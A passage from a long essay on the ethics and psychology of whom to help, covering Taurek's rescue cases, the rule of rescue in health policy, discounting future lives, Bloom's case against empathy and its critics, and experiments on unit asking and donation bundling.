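In Taurek's drug example, the drug is his own, and he accepts that the case changes when the resource belongs to everybody. He imagines a volcano threatening an island with many people at the north end and a few at the south, where a Coast Guard captain can reach only one end in time. Most people think the captain must go north, even if he has friends in the south. Taurek agrees that the captain may have this duty, but denies that it is because more deaths are worse. He argues that the ship belongs to all the islanders, who could have agreed beforehand to save the larger group because this gives each of them the best chance of survival.

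If any one of six islanders could turn out to be alone in the south, a policy of saving the larger group gives each person a five in six chance of rescue (83 per cent), compared with 50 per cent if a coin toss decides. Taurek admits that this reasoning fails if people know in advance that they live in the south, because they would be paying for a ship that would go to the others first.

The same test applies to the mine. Suppose all 1,001 miners choose a policy before anyone knows who will be stuck. If the company always pays for a rescue, each of them has about a 0.2 per cent chance of dying in an unrepaired mine. If it always pays for repairs, each has a 1 in 1,001 chance, or about 0.1 per cent, of being the one it leaves underground. Every miner is therefore more likely to survive if the company pays for repairs. So Frick's reason for preferring the risky vaccine, that it is in each person's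 interest beforehand, supports the repairs before the accident and the rescue after it.

Frick's defenders can answer that the woman underground deserves a justification today, and that what she would have accepted last year may be little comfort to her. But an official who sets policy for years ahead is mostly choosing for people whose fates aren't yet settled.

Francis describes a harder choice for officials, who can either save 100 Texans from certain death or protect eight million New Yorkers from a one in 10,000 chance that they will all die. The threat to New York amounts to 800 expected deaths, though almost certainly nobody there will die even without protection. Most contractualists would save the Texans, whether they judge by people's prospects or by outcomes, but Francis would protect New York. Someone who was equally likely to be any of these people would agree with him, because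 their risk of death would be about one in 10,000 if officials saved the Texans and about one in 80,000 if they protected New York. Governments face a version of this choice whenever they divide money between hospitals and preparing for an unlikely pandemic.

Officials also lack the permission Taurek had to choose who got his own drug. He gives the example of an army doctor with five sick soldiers and only a little of an army drug left, who can't give it to a foreign friend just because he would like to. Batson's students, who moved Sheri up a charity's waiting list, were in much the same position, except that they knew her only from an interview.

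### The rule of rescue

The bioethicist Albert Jonsen named the rule of rescue in 1986. He was describing a compulsion to rescue more than a principle, and he expected it to interfere with calculating the costs and benefits of medical technology. People disagree about whether it should also guide policy.

In 1990 Oregon drew up a list of treatments for its poorer residents, ranked largely by cost-effectiveness. Capping teeth ranked above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal, because the state could cap many teeth for the price of one operation. The physician David Hadorn argued that cost-effectiveness had conflicted with the rule of rescue, and Oregon revised the list. But the women who would need that surgery the following year were statistical victims. The objection to the list was that it let many small benefits outweigh a life, which is Scanlon's point about headaches. That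 objection does not support favouring patients one can name.

John McKie and Jeff Richardson (2003) defended the rule differently, arguing that people benefit from believing they live in a community that won't abandon them. This may be so, but the case for the rule then depends on whether that reassurance is worth more than the treatment other patients lose. Richard Cookson, Christopher McCabe and Aki Tsuchiya (2008) thought that a humane health service should allow exceptions when a doctor is deciding about a particular patient. They saw much less reason for a national body to exempt a whole group from the usual limits. Such a body doesn't know the patients in that group or those who would lose out.

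Australia's drug-subsidy committee recognises a rule of rescue for severe, life-shortening conditions that affect very few people and have no alternative treatment, where the drug would make a worthwhile difference. The rule supplements the committee's assessment of costs and benefits. Its criteria describe a disease, so they cover next year's patients as well as this year's. The rule therefore depends more on severity and rarity than on whether patients are identifiable.

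In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which treatments the health service should pay for. It measures benefit in QALYs, where one QALY is a year of life in full health. For many years it usually accepted treatments costing up to £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, and in December 2025 the British government announced a rise to between £25,000 and £35,000. In 2006 a panel of members of the public advised NICE to allow for the rule of rescue in exceptional cases. NICE declined, explaining in its 2008 guidance on social values that it also had to consider present and future patients who are anonymous and may have nobody to argue for them.

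NICE does give extra weight to severity. Since 2022 it has multiplied the QALYs from treatments for the most severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7, depending on how much healthy life patients stand to lose. With a weight of 1.7, a drug that costs £45,000 per QALY counts as though it cost about £26,500. These weights are consistent with the argument from equal claims, since sicker patients have stronger claims whether or not anybody has met them. NICE comes closest to a rule of rescue with some treatments for very rare diseases, for which it accepts much higher costs, of £100,000 per QALY or more.

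Politicians forget anonymous patients more easily than identified ones. In 2011 the government set up a Cancer Drugs Fund to pay for cancer drugs that NICE had not approved, after years of newspaper stories about patients who couldn't get them. Ajay Aggarwal and colleagues examined 47 drug uses that the fund covered in 2015 and found trial evidence of longer survival for only 18, with a typical gain of about three months.

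### When people live

Economists often give future benefits less weight than present ones. Few people object if this only allows for the chance that the help won't arrive, but giving benefits less weight simply because they come later is more controversial.

Suppose a health programme could either save ten people now or try to save twenty people in 50 years, with a 60 per cent chance of success. Someone who allows only for uncertainty expects the later option to save twelve people and chooses it. Someone who also discounts lives by 2 per cent for each year of delay divides the twelve by 1.02^50, or about 2.69, gets about 4.5, and chooses to save the ten. If the later option were certain to work, the first person would count all twenty lives in full, but the second would count them as 7.4 and still choose the ten.

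In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued against giving harms less weight just because they happen later. If I leave broken glass in a wood and it cuts a child a hundred years later, I have harmed that child, and it seems no excuse that she hadn't been born when I left it. He also pointed out that at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, one death next year outweighs a billion deaths in 500 years. Parfit thought that people use a discount rate as a crude substitute for other considerations, such as uncertainty, which they should count separately because none of them grows steadily with time. The Stern Review on climate change (2006) took a similar approach, discounting future welfare by only 0.1 per cent a year to allow for the chance that humanity won't survive. At that rate, people a century from now get about 90 per cent of full weight.

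Parfit's opponents worry that if all future generations count fully, people today might have to give up nearly everything to invest for them, because there may be a great many of them. Parfit replied that if such a sacrifice is too much to ask, we should say so, and not pretend that later people matter less. This is a good reply, because a limit on sacrifice would also protect people from excessive demands by their contemporaries, and nobody takes that to show that contemporaries count for less.

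Andreas Mogensen has developed a better case for some priority to the present, which he calls discounting for kinship. Parents may favour their children over strangers, and our ties to later generations weaken as they get further away. Parfit had already considered this idea and objected that such a discount should stop at some point, because even the most distant stranger counts for something. Mogensen answers Parfit's objections but accepts that the approach has limits. One is that most people alive in 2050 will be no more closely related to a given person today than people alive in 2300. Mogensen argues that these limits mostly disappear when the global community decides together, as it must about climate change, because the next generation are the children of the whole group making the decision.

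That argument applies better to a climate treaty than to a donor choosing between strangers. Coleman and DeSteno's participants gave slightly less to people who would fall ill in 200 years than to people who were already ill. This was no moral mistake if they doubted that the money would do any good by then. But if they gave less because they felt less for people so far in the future, kinship is a weak justification, since they weren't related to the people who were already ill either.

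## The argument against empathy as a moral guide, and the replies

If people feel more for some strangers than for others in equal need, perhaps they should stop using their feelings to decide whom to help. Two works titled *Against Empathy* defend a version of this idea. One is a philosophy paper by Prinz (2011), and the other is a magazine essay by the psychologist Bloom (2014), who expanded it into a book two years later.

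Bloom compares affective empathy to a spotlight because it falls on particular people, usually those who are nearby, familiar or suffering now, regardless of how many others need help. He and Prinz think affective empathy can also do harm, for instance by making people eager to punish whoever hurt the victim, or by wearing out doctors. But people have other motives for helping. Bloom emphasizes compassion, which he thinks avoids these faults when reasoning guides it. If he is right, people should decide whom to help without affective empathy.

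Prinz adds that people don't need empathy to tell right from wrong. Someone can condemn tax evasion without picturing a victim. A witness to a robbery feels angry with the robber, while the victim may mostly feel frightened, so the witness's disapproval isn't a copy of the victim's emotion. This seems right, but people who judge correctly may still do nothing. *Why Does Empathy Matter for Morality?* (2019) makes the related reply that moral competence involves more than judgement.

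### What Bloom objects to

Bloom does not object to perspective-taking, which he considers morally neutral because it is as useful to a con man as to a nurse. He enjoys affective empathy in sport, in fiction and with his children. But in his 2016 lecture *Against Empathy*, he says that when he tells his therapist he is anxious about his book, he doesn't want her to become anxious too, because then he would have two problems.

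Some critics think Bloom's definition makes empathy too easy to argue against. Current Affairs' *Empathy* (2017) objects that most people use the word for imagining what it is like to be someone else, so as to understand and care about them. Bloom could accept nearly all of that and call it something different. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, raise an objection that is harder for him to answer. They point out that if you empathise with a man who has hit his thumb with a hammer, your own thumb doesn't hurt. You vividly imagine the pain, which is more than working out that he is in pain but less than feeling it. However, they accept that empathy in their sense also favours the near and the present and can't extend to large numbers of people, so changing the definition doesn't answer the charge of bias.

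### How much the spotlight distorts

There is good evidence that people feel more for some people than for others. In experiments with hundreds of people each, Americans felt more for members of an invented team if it was their own, and more for Mary if she was ill now rather than decades later. Bloom also cites brain scans of football fans, in which regions that respond to pain were less active when the man getting a shock supported a rival team. That evidence is weaker, because the samples were small and those regions respond to many things besides pain.

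In the largest replications, people either felt about the same for one child as for eight or felt more for the eight. Bloom told his audience that numerous experiments show people caring more about one person than about eight, and that claim needs correcting. People were still insensitive to scope, since even those who felt more for eight children didn't feel anything like eight times as much.

These feelings also may not affect what people give very much. People's feelings for those who are ill today and those who will be ill in 200 years differed much more than their gifts did, and Chan and Feldman's participants still favoured children at home when told to ignore their feelings.

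### Anger on a victim's behalf

Bloom argues that leaders who want a war tell stories about victims, and that some rhetoric against immigrants appeals to compassion in the same way. His example is Ann Coulter's book *Adios, America*, which dwells on rapes by immigrants. In one of his experiments, people read about journalists kidnapped, tortured and killed in Egypt or Kenya, then chose among American responses ranging from doing nothing to a ground invasion. People with more empathy favoured harsher responses.

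Persson and Savulescu reply that the aggression comes from a desire to punish wrongdoers, and that empathy for the victim only amplifies it. Empathy for the offender can restrain it, as Bloom admits in his book. But people rarely feel for both sides equally, and someone who has just read about a murdered journalist is unlikely to imagine the kidnapper's feelings. Bloom's experiment, however, compared people who already differed in empathy, so it can't show that empathy made anyone more aggressive.

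Bloom's best-known political example is Willie Horton, a prisoner who raped a woman while on weekend release from a Massachusetts prison. The state ended the release programme, although Bloom says analyses at the time suggested that it was reducing crime. People could feel for the woman Horton attacked, but they could not identify anyone the programme had spared from crime. The case illustrates well how statistical victims are overlooked. It is less useful for showing that empathy does harm, since many voters were probably afraid for themselves, and the campaign advertisements about Horton, who was black, played on racial fear.

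Bloom also says that dozens or hundreds of studies have found no link between low empathy and aggression, which is only a slight exaggeration. David Vachon, Donald Lynam and Jarrod Johnson pooled the research in 2014 and found a correlation of −.11, so empathy accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in aggression. The correlation was somewhat stronger for verbal aggression, at −.20. Persson and Savulescu suspect that empathy matters more for psychopaths, who also fail to imagine their own future suffering and so have little fear of punishment.

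### Burnout and the training experiments

Bloom argues that doctors who feel their patients' pain will burn out and won't help their patients much. When his uncle had cancer, the doctors he liked were calm and clear and didn't share his anxiety. A former hospital social worker in the audience disagreed. She had seen new doctors burn out when they felt less connected to their patients, while those who loved listening to patients kept working into their sixties and seventies. Bloom replied that she was describing understanding, not shared pain.

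A 2013 survey of more than 7,000 physicians by Ezequiel Gleichgerrcht and Jean Decety suggests that they were both partly right. Physicians prone to personal distress reported more exhaustion, while those who scored high on compassion or perspective-taking got more satisfaction from their work. But exhausted doctors may also become more easily distressed, so the survey doesn't show which comes first.

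Bloom's case for compassion owes a lot to the neuroscientist Tania Singer and to Matthieu Ricard, a Buddhist monk who worked with her. When Bloom told Ricard that he was writing a book against empathy, Ricard thought the argument was too obvious to need writing. In a study published in 2014, Olga Klimecki, Singer, Ricard and Susanne Leiberg trained about 25 people first to share other people's suffering and then to feel compassion. A similar number practised memory techniques instead. Both groups watched videos of people in distress before and after each stage.

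After the empathy training, participants felt worse when they watched the videos, and brain regions associated with empathy for pain became more active. After the compassion training, their bad feelings returned to about the earlier level, they reported more positive feelings, and a different set of regions became more active. The memory group didn't show these changes, so seeing more videos can't be the only cause.

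But everyone in the first group learned empathy before compassion, so the experiment can't show what compassion training does to people who haven't just spent days practising empathy. The results support Bloom's claim about burnout, but they don't show whether compassion is fairer than empathy, because the researchers measured feelings and brain activity, not decisions about whom to help.

Other experiments did measure helping. Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer found in 2011 that people who had taken a short compassion training helped strangers more in a computer game than people who had practised memory techniques. In a 2013 experiment by Helen Weng and colleagues, 41 people spent two weeks learning either compassion or a way of calming their own emotions. They then watched one player treat another unfairly and could spend their own money to make up some of the victim's loss. Those who had learned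 compassion spent nearly twice as much.

Both samples were small, and other research on meditation gives some reason for caution. Ute Kreplin, Miguel Farias and Inti Brazil pooled the randomised trials in 2018 and found that meditation increased compassion only when a co-author of the study had taught it, and only compared with people on a waiting list, not people who did another activity. Meditation had no effect on prejudice. None of these helping experiments made participants choose between one victim and several, or between a compatriot and a foreigner.

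### Does compassion have the same faults?

Bloom (2017), in *Empathy and Its Discontents*, calls compassion "a better prod to moral action" than empathy. In a commentary on that article, Västfjäll, Erlandsson and colleagues (2017) agree that empathy is a poor guide but think compassion is equally poor without deliberate analysis. They also object that Bloom defines empathy consistently but compassion in several ways. Most importantly, they point out that much of the research he uses against empathy measured something closer to compassion.

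This is a serious objection, and it applies to Bloom's favourite experiment, about Sheri Summers and the waiting list. Batson's questionnaires asked how sympathetic and softhearted people felt, not whether they shared the sufferer's pain, so what he called "empathy" was compassion. If the experiment is evidence against either feeling, it is at least as likely to be evidence against compassion, which Bloom recommends, as against empathy.

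Compassion seems to share some of empathy's faults but not others. It was weaker for Russian children in Majumder and colleagues' study and for people suffering in the future in Coleman and DeSteno's, but group size did not reliably reduce it in the pooled studies. Five years after replying to Bloom, Västfjäll, Slovic and Tinghög were on a team whose participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one. The evidence therefore supports their criticism better on favouritism towards people who are near or suffering now than on group size.

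Bloom answers that compassion is more diffuse than empathy. We can't feel the pain of millions of people, but we can be concerned about them, or about people who are not yet born. This is true, but it doesn't show that compassion usually extends to such people. Persson and Savulescu think the two feelings are biased in the same ways because empathy is the source of compassion. Bloom rejects this. In his final response to a 2014 forum, which Boston Review summarises, he calls the idea that the two come as a package "almost surely mistaken".

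The evidence supports Bloom on that point. In 2016 he, Matthew Jordan and Dorsa Amir found that people's tendency to share others' feelings and their concern for others were distinct traits. Concern predicted generosity, while a tendency to share feelings either didn't predict it or was associated with slightly less of it. But concern can be biased towards the same people as shared feeling is. A donor may feel concern for a child in the news and none for a child in Malawi, without sharing the pain of either.

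### Can people widen their empathy?

Prinz thinks the bias is built into empathy, whose function is to keep people in close relationships in step with one another. He writes that we can no more overcome empathy's limits than "ride a bicycle across the ocean". The psychologist Jamil Zaki disagrees in *Empathy Is a Moral Force*. He argues that people often choose, consciously or not, whether to empathize. They avoid it when it would cost them money or put them at a disadvantage in a contest, and try harder to empathize when they are lonely or believe that their friends value it. On this view, people who feel little for outsiders are often unwilling rather than unable to feel more, so changing their motives could widen their concern.

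Zaki's evidence includes studies he ran with Karina Schumann and Carol Dweck. People who believed that empathy can grow, or whom the researchers had persuaded that it can, were more willing to make an effort to empathise when it was difficult. But when Tagesson and colleagues later tested similar messages, they generally raised neither empathy nor giving. Zaki's practical claim, that people can learn to feel in a less biased way, therefore has much less support than it seemed to have in 2017. His general account could still be right, since a few sentences on a screen are a weak way to change anyone's motives.

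Persson and Savulescu suggest a more deliberate method. A smoker barely imagines the lung cancer he may get in thirty years, but he can make himself imagine it because he knows that the pain will be just as real when it comes. Similarly, someone who reads about a famine can imagine the hunger of one person picked at random, then remember that the hunger is as bad for each of the others. They admit that this will never make us care in proportion to the number of people suffering.

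Vivid imagining of this kind raised people's feelings both for Mary in the distant future and for the child at Christmas, but it did not raise donations in the Christmas experiment, the only one of the two that measured them. Persson and Savulescu's method also depends on reasoning at each important step, since the donor has to decide that the famine deserves attention, choose the person at random and multiply. Bloom could reply that somebody who can do all this already knows where to send the money, and needs to imagine the hunger only for motivation.

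### Who would help without it?

The main reason for thinking that we can't do without empathy is that we need something to move us to act. Bloom agrees with Hume that working out the right thing to do doesn't make anyone do it, but he thinks people have plenty of other motives, such as guilt, shame, concern for their reputation and a sincere wish for a better world. Prinz prefers to rely on anger at injustice, guilt and joy in helping. He believes that people can direct these feelings at types of action, such as torture or theft, whether or not the victim is like them.

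Prinz also doubts that empathy motivates people much. He cites research by Steven Neuberg and colleagues in which it increased helping only when helping required little or no sacrifice. Persson and Savulescu point out that this fits badly with his other complaint, that empathy makes people push one patient ahead of others. The two claims are compatible, however, if empathy mostly affects decisions in which other people make the sacrifice, as they did in Sheri's case.

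Anger also has gaps as a moral guide, because an earthquake or a congenital disease has no culprit to be angry with. Persson and Savulescu add that parents can teach a child to feel outrage at working on Sundays as easily as at cruelty, and that we can't tell the difference without some concern for the people who get hurt. Prinz would probably agree in part, since he thinks concern avoids many of empathy's problems, but he doubts it can be the foundation of moral judgement.

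Persson and Savulescu ask where that concern comes from. Someone who grabs a stranger to stop her stepping in front of a bus has no time to empathise, but they suggest that he may have acquired the habit by empathising with people in danger many times before. Bloom, a developmental psychologist, disagrees. He says that children aged one to three show plenty of kindness and concern, and that the kind of empathy he is criticising develops late and unreliably. If so, concern doesn't need empathy to get started. Newborns do cry when they hear other babies cry, but they may be catching a mood without any idea that somebody else is upset.

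Västfjäll, Erlandsson and colleagues defend emotion on practical grounds, citing the monthly gifts that followed the photograph of Alan Kurdi. These gifts are good evidence that an intense reaction to one child can start useful giving, but we can't tell from them what the reaction was. A donor could have been sad, ashamed of Europe or simply concerned.

The two sides agree more than the titles of their works suggest. Zaki accepts that for large groups and for policy, utilitarian principles, which aim at the most good for the most people, are a better guide than feeling. He wants individuals to bring their feelings into line with such principles because feeling makes people act more readily. He also cites evidence that help does more for both the giver and the recipient when it is motivated by feeling. In one study, older people who volunteered had a lower risk of death only if they did it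 for the sake of others. Bloom writes in his book that if he could genetically engineer a child, he would be wary of removing empathy, and would make sure that reasoning could override it. Persson and Savulescu reasonably see this as the same as their own view.

People can follow that advice without feeling less. When they notice that they are about to choose whom to help because of a feeling, they can check the decision some other way.

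### Effective altruists and kidney donors

If empathy hindered impartial helping, people who go to great lengths for strangers should have less empathy than others, or at least the more empathic among them should be less impartial. Kyle Law and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*. They recruited 119 effective altruists through the movement's online forums and Peter Singer's Twitter account, and 65 people who had given an organ to a stranger, nearly always a kidney. The control group was 176 members of the public with similar backgrounds.

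The effective altruists reported giving away an average of 15.6 per cent of their income and the organ donors 10.5 per cent, compared with 3.7 per cent for the controls. Both groups of altruists also reported volunteering more than twice as much time as the controls.

The organ donors were more empathetic than the controls. They reported more compassion, found it easier to identify their own feelings and had fewer psychopathic traits. The effective altruists scored about the same as the controls on these measures and were worse at recognising emotions in written statements. But they reasoned better, solving more problems designed to tempt people into a quick wrong answer, and enjoyed thinking more. The organ donors did worse than the controls on one set of such problems and better on another.

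Law and colleagues then combined the main empathy measures into one score and the main reasoning measures into another. Within each group, they tested whether either score predicted seven kinds of helping after controlling for the other. The table shows where a higher score went with significantly more helping.

| Measure | Higher empathy | Higher reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Approving of people who help distant strangers when that does more good than helping someone close | Effective altruists | Effective altruists, controls |
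| Giving money to others, near and distant, instead of keeping a smaller sum | Effective altruists, controls | None |
| Believing in helping people regardless of closeness | All three groups | Effective altruists |
| Believing in doing the most good | None | Effective altruists, organ donors |
| Choosing effective over ineffective charities in 16 decisions | Effective altruists, organ donors | Effective altruists, organ donors |
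| Share of income given to charity | Controls | None |
| Time spent volunteering | None | None |

Empathy predicted more helping in nine of the 21 cases, and reasoning did in seven. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 21, so both patterns are probably real. Empathy never significantly predicted less helping, but reasoning sometimes did. Effective altruists who scored higher on reasoning tended to give away less of their income and volunteer less. Law and colleagues suggest that these people may think harder about what else they could do with the money.

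These results count against the idea that warm people must be partial. But they fit Bloom's position better than Law and colleagues suggest, because the study's empathy score hardly measures affective empathy. It combines compassion, the ability to identify one's own feelings and a lack of psychopathic traits. Bloom recommends compassion and doesn't object to the other two. Some of the psychopathy questions are also about callousness and selfishness, so it isn't surprising that people who deny having these traits are more generous. The survey did include a measure of empathy for outsiders, which is closer to what Bloom has in mind, but the three groups did not differ significantly on it and it wasn't part of the combined score.

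The results offer Bloom some support on effectiveness. Within each group, empathy did not predict a belief in doing the most good, and the organ donors, the most empathic group, believed in it less than the controls did. But the donors chose effective charities more often than the controls did, so their stated principles don't fully predict their choices.

In what they describe as an exploratory analysis, Law and colleagues also looked for combined effects of reasoning and empathy. Among the controls, better reasoning was associated with more interest in doing the most good in people high in empathy, but with less interest in people low in empathy. This is the result that best fits the idea that the two work together, but it concerns attitudes in one group of 176 people, and nobody has repeated it.

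The study is correlational, so it can't show that raising someone's empathy or reasoning would change whom they help. Giving a kidney may make people more compassionate, or lead them to describe themselves that way. The effective altruists had chosen a movement that prizes reasoning and effectiveness, and many had presumably read arguments like Bloom's, so their answers partly reflect what they had learned to value. With only 65 organ donors, the study could easily have missed correlations below about .34. A person's general level of compassion may also have little to do with how they respond to seeing a particular child's face, which is the situation Bloom worries about.

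### Empathy in American politics

From 2025 the dispute became political. In February that year Elon Musk, then an adviser to President Trump, said on Joe Rogan's podcast that "the fundamental weakness of Western civilization is empathy". He was referring to generosity to illegal immigrants, and added that people should care about others but have empathy for civilisation as a whole. The theologian Joe Rigney published *The Sin of Empathy*, which warns Christians against sharing people's feelings so completely that they lose their own judgement. In American Reformer's *Once More Unto the Empathetic Breach*, he defends his case against "untethered empathy" from critics such as Russell Moore, who commends empathetic imagination. On the other side, the Episcopal bishop Mariann Budde asked Trump in a sermon to have mercy on immigrants and others who were afraid. After Vice-President JD Vance said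 that people should love their family first and the rest of the world last, Pope Francis wrote to American bishops that Christian love does not spread outwards in that way. Bloom's argument gives little support to caring less about foreigners, since one of his main complaints is that empathy leaves distant people out.

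## Ways to correct for the distortion

People might divide their help more evenly if they knew about the bias. Small and colleagues tested this in the Rokia experiment by giving half of the participants a short lesson before the appeal. These participants read that people typically react more strongly to specific people in trouble than to statistics, as when the public gave generously to Jessica McClure but reacted weakly to the thousands of children who would die in car accidents the next year.

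The lesson removed the gap, but only by reducing donations. People who read about Rokia gave an average of $1.36 after the lesson, compared with $2.83 without it. People who read the statistics gave about the same with the lesson ($1.26) as without it ($1.17). Overall, those who had the lesson gave about a third less.

### Does thinking make people less generous?

Small and colleagues worried that participants had taken the lesson as a hint that people give too much to identified victims, so they gave 99 other people one of two versions. One group read that people react more strongly to specific victims, and the other that people react less strongly to statistics. If participants were following a hint, the second version should have raised gifts to the statistical victims. Average gifts ranged from $1.00 to $1.43 across the combinations of lesson and appeal, with no significant differences.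 But each combination had only about 25 people, so only a large difference would have shown up.

The next experiment, with 159 participants, used statistics instead of the lesson. People who read about Rokia and also saw statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.43 on average, compared with $2.38 from those who read about Rokia alone. Rokia's need and the promise that the money would go to her were the same in both cases. The statistics may have made helping one child seem insignificant, or made people rely less on their feelings for her.

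In the last experiment, 165 people did one of two exercises before seeing an appeal. Some solved arithmetic problems, such as how far an object moving at five feet per minute travels in 360 seconds. Others wrote down what they felt when they heard words such as "baby". People gave Rokia $1.19 after the arithmetic and $2.34 after the feelings exercise, but gifts to the statistical victims differed little ($1.54 and $1.45). Every group did an exercise, so the arithmetic may have lowered gifts to Rokia or the feelings exercise may have raised them. The first explanation is more likely, because $2.34 is close to what people gave her in the previous experiment.

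When Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the Rokia study in 2024, they included both the lesson and the combination of story and statistics. They found no preference for the identified child, so there was no bias for either method to remove. Their participants only imagined giving, and they did not repeat the arithmetic experiment. Still, the original warning that insight into the bias makes people callous now rests on a few small studies.

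The warning may still be partly right. Moche and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which encouraging people to deliberate made them more sensitive to the number of victims. This happened because people gave less to the single child, without giving more to the group.

Deliberation can also increase help. Small and colleagues describe a study by Linda Skitka and others in which people judged whether patients with AIDS deserved subsidised drugs. When a second task distracted them, both liberals and conservatives gave less to patients they blamed for catching the disease. Liberals who could concentrate gave those patients as much as they gave other patients. Thinking seems to move people away from their first reaction, so it should reduce help when that reaction was sympathetic and increase it when it was unsympathetic. Teaching people about bias might therefore help refugees or prisoners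 more than it helps a charity with an appealing child on its posters.

Small and colleagues also suggest a reason not to correct the bias. The money that went to Jessica McClure could have saved more lives elsewhere, but without cases like hers many people might give nothing. A lopsided distribution might therefore be the best one available, and charities seem to recognise this when they use a poster child to raise money for a general cause. This argument depends on identified victims bringing in extra money, and in the large replications they brought in hardly any. A charity that uses one child's story to pay for its general work should say so.

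Another approach is to make the statistics more moving. Some designers draw the people behind a statistic as human figures in a chart, but *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026) cites research suggesting that this has at best a small effect on helping. Vivid imagining did not increase donations in the Christmas experiment either.

### Asking about one child first

*Unit Asking* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that costs a charity almost nothing. A charity raising money for 20 poor children first asks donors how much they would hypothetically give to help one of the children, then how much they will actually give to help all 20.

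Asking people what they would give to help one child, and then what they would give to help 20, works because people are usually bad at taking numbers into account but like to be consistent. Simmons (2013) explains in *A New Way To Increase Charitable Donations* that if one group is asked about one child and another about 20, the two groups name virtually the same amount. But someone who has just said $10 for one child will feel awkward about saying $10 for 20, and may say $30 instead.

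Hsee and colleagues tested the effect of asking donors to consider one recipient before the whole group, in both real and imaginary fund-raisers. In one, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Bringing In More Donations to the Cause*, 101 wealthy business students could support the research of 70 doctoral students. Those who first considered a single student gave more than six times as much as the others. Most charities could probably expect a smaller increase, since a few large gifts from rich people can dominate the average in a group of about fifty.

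Moche and colleagues found smaller but still substantial effects with hypothetical donations. In the first of the kindergarten experiments, people offered an average of $89.92 for the 20 children if they had first considered one child, and $47.09 if they had not. Because offers varied widely, the standardized effect was modest (d of about 0.25), but it appeared in all four experiments that tested the method. In the experiment about the children's cancer hospital, the averages were $78.78 and $41.94.

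Even so, unit asking falls far short of making concern proportional to the number of people in need. In their last experiment, Moche and colleagues described the kindergarten as having either 20 or 200 poor children:

| | Offer for 20 children | Offer for 200 children | Per child (20) | Per child (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only about the whole group | $38.94 | $74.98 | $1.95 | $0.37 |
| Asked first about one child or five | $62.92 | $203.67 | $3.15 | $1.02 |

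With unit asking, people offered about 3.2 times as much for ten times as many children. That ratio is almost exactly the square root of ten, so on these figures the method moved people roughly onto the curve used earlier to illustrate Slovic's psychic numbing. The $203.67 figure is uncertain by about $80 in either direction because a few people made very large offers. Other researchers varied the group size in four studies and found that unit asking produced a one-time increase in offers, which did not grow with the number of people in need.

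One reason for the shortfall is that consistency requires only that donors give more to help more children, so a donor who says $10 for one child and $15 for 200 is already consistent. Another is that few people who would give $10 to one child could afford $2,000 for 200. Donations also shouldn't necessarily rise in proportion to the number of children, because a dollar may do as much good in a small kindergarten as in a large one. A donor with a limited budget needs to know what each dollar achieves, and unit asking doesn't help with that. It increases giving to the group in the appeal, whether or not another group needs the money more, and the experiments don't show whether the extra money comes out of other donations.

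### Giving to the favourite and the effective charity

A donor who cares about one cause can still support another. People who had given a kidney to a stranger were unusually compassionate, yet they chose effective charities more often than the public did. In *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching*, Caviola and Greene (2023) tried to persuade ordinary donors to support highly effective charities without asking them to give up their favourites.

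In their main experiment, Americans named their favourite charity and read about one that treats children for parasitic worms, which experts consider about 100 times as effective as a typical charity. They could give away up to $100 and keep the rest. The researchers carried out the decision of one participant, chosen at random, so each person had only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that their choice would count. Some participants could give to only one of the two charities, while others could also split their gift equally between them:

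| Options | All to favourite | Half to each | All to effective charity | Average gift to effective charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite or effective | 82% | – | 18% | $8.23 |
| Favourite, effective or split | 46% | 52% | 3% | $14.51 |

Allowing people to split their donation between their favourite charity and an effective one increased donations to the effective charity by 76 per cent. Total giving did not change, so the extra money came from the favourites' share. Nearly everybody who would have given only to the effective charity chose to split instead, but the people who moved from their favourite to a split more than made up for this.

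Splitting a donation appeals to donors partly because giving half to a favourite charity feels almost as good as giving it everything. In another experiment, people chose between giving everything to their favourite and splitting the donation in various proportions. When the favourite's share rose from 10 to 40 per cent, the proportion who chose to split rose from 31 to 46 per cent. Raising the share from 60 to 90 per cent added only five percentage points.

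The appeal of splitting a donation between charities looks like the preference for diversification that Chan and Feldman count as a bias, and bundling makes use of it. But a taste for variety can't fully explain that appeal. When Caviola and Greene offered people a choice of partner for their favourite charity, 56 per cent picked the one described as highly effective, and about a fifth picked each of the others.

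Bundling did not make people more generous in these experiments. Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025) had more encouraging results with 2,248 people who could give real money to British charities. People gave more when they could donate to several charities rather than one, and when the list of charities was longer, though the longer list added only about 4p to an average gift of £1.59.

Caviola and Greene then added matching funds, which are extra donations that depend on what the donor does. They offered 5 per cent extra to people who gave everything to their favourite charity, 25 per cent to those who split their gift and 50 per cent to those who gave everything to the effective charity. This raised the average gift to the effective charity from $17.77 to $27.47. The matching cost $3.73 per person, so each matching dollar brought the effective charity about $2.60 more from participants. In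 a small further test, 34 per cent of participants were willing to put the effective charity's share of their own gift into the matching fund, which would have more than covered the cost of the matching.

The researchers launched the scheme as a website, Giving Multiplier, in November 2020. By the end of 2021 it had raised more than $1.5 million from 3,450 donations. Among donors who let the researchers use their data, 73 per cent had never heard of the effective charity they supported. Donors reported that 65 per cent of the money went to effective charities they would not otherwise have given it to.

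According to the site's own figures, donors had given about $6.1 million in 15,322 donations by mid-June 2026, and about 64 per cent of the money had gone to the recommended charities. The annual total fell in 2022 and 2023 but reached a record of about $1.8 million in 2025. The recommended charities' share was between 54 and 71 per cent in every full year, so donors remained willing to split their gifts after the site was no longer new.

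These donors chose to visit a site that promotes effective giving, and Caviola and Greene point out that the site is not a controlled experiment. Its results show that some people will give this way, but not how many would if their bank or favourite charity offered the option. Americans give more than $480 billion a year, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Nudging donors toward more effective giving* (2023), and the site handles a tiny fraction of that. The method may also depend on where donors live. Among Indian participants, 42 per cent chose the effective charity even without the option to split, and adding the option did not increase support for that charity.

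### Deciding before the appeal arrives

Donors can also correct for the distortion themselves by comparing charities side by side on a common measure, such as the cost of preventing one death or adding a year of healthy life. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* concludes that most donors care about cost-effectiveness but can't judge it when they see only one charity.

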